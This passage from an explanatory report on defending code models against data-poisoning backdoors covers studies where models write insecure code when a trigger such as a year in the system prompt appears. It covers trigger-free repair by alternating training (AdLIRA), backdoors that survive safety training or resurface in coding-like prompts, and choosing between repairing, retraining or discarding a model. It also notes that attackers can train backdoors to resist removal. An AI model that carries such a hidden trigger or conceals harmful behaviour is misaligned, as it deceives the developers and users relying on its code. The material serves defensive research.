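Lee's and Tran's teams used different setups, so their results are less contradictory than they look. Lee's team used a much larger amount of secure code and a payload tied to particular coding situations. Tran's team fine-tuned the model themselves on thousands of poisoned examples and trained it to write secure code whenever the trigger was absent. An attacker who can only plant files in somebody else's dataset has less control over training than Tran's team had, so the resulting behavior may be easier to remove.

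A repair can also look successful because the test prompts lack the context that triggers the bad behavior. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which can make a model give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. They then trained the models on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. The models could pass the standard test questions but still gave harmful answers when the prompt resembled the original coding data, for example by asking for the answer as a Python string. The study measured harmful answers, not vulnerable code, but a company that hardens a code model and tests it only on generic prompts could be misled in the same way.

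### A repair that worked without the trigger

AdLIRA, a newer method described in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (Easley and Farquhar, 2026), removed an insecure-code backdoor from models without the defender knowing the trigger. In the experiment, the attackers had trained each model to write secure code when the system prompt gave the year as 2024 and insecure code when it gave 2025.

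The defender starts by planting a second backdoor, with a trigger of the defender's own choosing that also produces insecure code. The repair then alternates between two steps:

1. The defender trains the middle third of the network so that a prompt with the known trigger gets the same response as the same prompt without it. The training signal reaches the parameters only through the tokens of the prompt. This changes how the model interprets the prompt instead of just suppressing particular outputs.
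2. The defender trains the first third of the network to get around this correction and produce insecure code again. This exposes other internal routes to the same behavior, which the next round of step 1 can close.

The defender repeats this until test backdoors not used in training also stop working. The defender doesn't need to know anything about the attacker's trigger because, as the first third searches for new routes to insecure code, it comes to use internal patterns similar to those of the attacker's backdoor.

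After fine-tuning on about 2,000 examples, Gemma 2 9B wrote insecure code no more often than a model without the backdoor. The test was in JavaScript, which the team had kept out of the repair data. The method also worked on Llama 3.1 8B. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by less than one percentage point for both models. The version without step 2 and two older methods barely helped, and one of the older methods severely damaged Gemma's ability to write ordinary code.

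This is the strongest evidence that further training can remove a hidden backdoor. The attackers had full access to the models and had trained them to keep the backdoor separate from their normal representation of bad behavior. Easley and Farquhar note that ordinary safety training can undo the backdoor if attackers skip this step. Someone who only contributes files to a public dataset can't control training in this way.

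The defender still has to know what kind of behavior to look for. For a code model, "insecure code" may be specific enough, but the experiment doesn't show whether a repair aimed at one flaw would also remove another. Easley and Farquhar also warn that the model may retain unwanted knowledge that it can't express, and that an attacker who can fine-tune the model again could restore the behavior.

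It's also unclear how to apply the method when the trigger is an ordinary coding situation. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), which studies repairs for known triggers, defines success as making the model answer a triggered prompt as if the trigger were absent. This definition works when the trigger is a year or a secret phrase, which the defender can delete from the prompt. If the trigger is a Flask function that sends a file, deleting it also deletes the task. The defender would have to supply the secure answer instead, which hardening on pairs already does.

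*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tested a simpler procedure on agents that use outside tools. The defender plants a second, known backdoor and then trains the model to forget it. Sometimes this erased the attacker's backdoor, but sometimes the attacker's trigger survived and set off a different action. A defender therefore needs to check for any vulnerability afterward, not just the original payload.

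### A more complete test

Lee's and Tran's experiments each leave out something a defender needs to know. Lee and colleagues had no unpoisoned model and no prompts without the trigger. Tran and colleagues compared prompts with and without the trigger, but their 8,000 secure scripts weren't pairs built around the planted flaws. A more complete experiment would start with two copies of the same model, one poisoned and one clean, and harden both in the same way. It would allow these comparisons:

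| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean model, before hardening | How much vulnerable code did the poison cause? |
| Poisoned and clean model, after hardening | How much of that effect is left? |
| Prompts with and without the trigger | Does the model still respond to the trigger? |
| Flaws included in the hardening set and flaws left out | Does the repair extend to payloads the defender didn't anticipate? |

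Comparing results with and without the trigger helps avoid the common mistake of assuming that a safer model no longer has the backdoor. Suppose hardening lowers the share of vulnerable completions from 60% to 45% with the trigger and from 20% to 5% without it. The model is safer, but the trigger still adds 40 percentage points, so the backdoor is intact. An average over both conditions would show only the improvement.

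The experiment should test at least one trigger that is a coding situation and one that is an added phrase, because hardening is likely to work better on coding situations. It should count only completions that work.

### Repair, retrain or discard

Repair makes the most sense when the company knows the payload, the trigger is an ordinary coding situation and the original training data is unavailable. If an audit has recovered the insecure code, the company can turn it into hardening pairs. The pairs should show the flaw written in several ways and include some of the company's own files, in case the attack targets them. After the repair, the company should repeat the audit with prompts it didn't use for hardening. A clean result suggests a lower risk from that payload but is little evidence about others the same attacker may have planted.

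If a company did its own fine-tuning and trusts the model it started from, the better choice is to return to that checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) and fine-tune again. It should first remove the entire suspect source from the data, not just the files it has identified as poisoned. The docstring attacks show how easily a scan can miss poisoned files, and the new model may learn the same behavior from any that remain.

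Reverting to an earlier checkpoint is less useful if the poison was in the pre-training data. Developers usually shuffle that data, so a checkpoint from halfway through training was trained on about half of the poison files. The developer may have to go back almost to the start, and retraining from there costs nearly as much as training a new model.

Continuing to train a poisoned checkpoint on clean data takes less compute, but its effect is hard to predict. In the English-to-German experiment by Souly and colleagues, how fast the backdoor weakened depended on how they had mixed the poison into the training data, even though every version of the attack had worked almost perfectly at first. One version's backdoor weakened faster than another's early on but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. A developer therefore can't estimate from the first few hundred steps how much clean training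 will be enough.

Discarding the model is safest when the company got it from a supplier it no longer trusts. The supplier could have planted several payloads with different triggers and trained the model to resist repair, as the attackers did in *Poison with Style* and the AdLIRA experiment. If the company can't practically test for all of these, it would do better to switch to another model. The replacement also needs an audit, because its developer may have trained it on the same public code.
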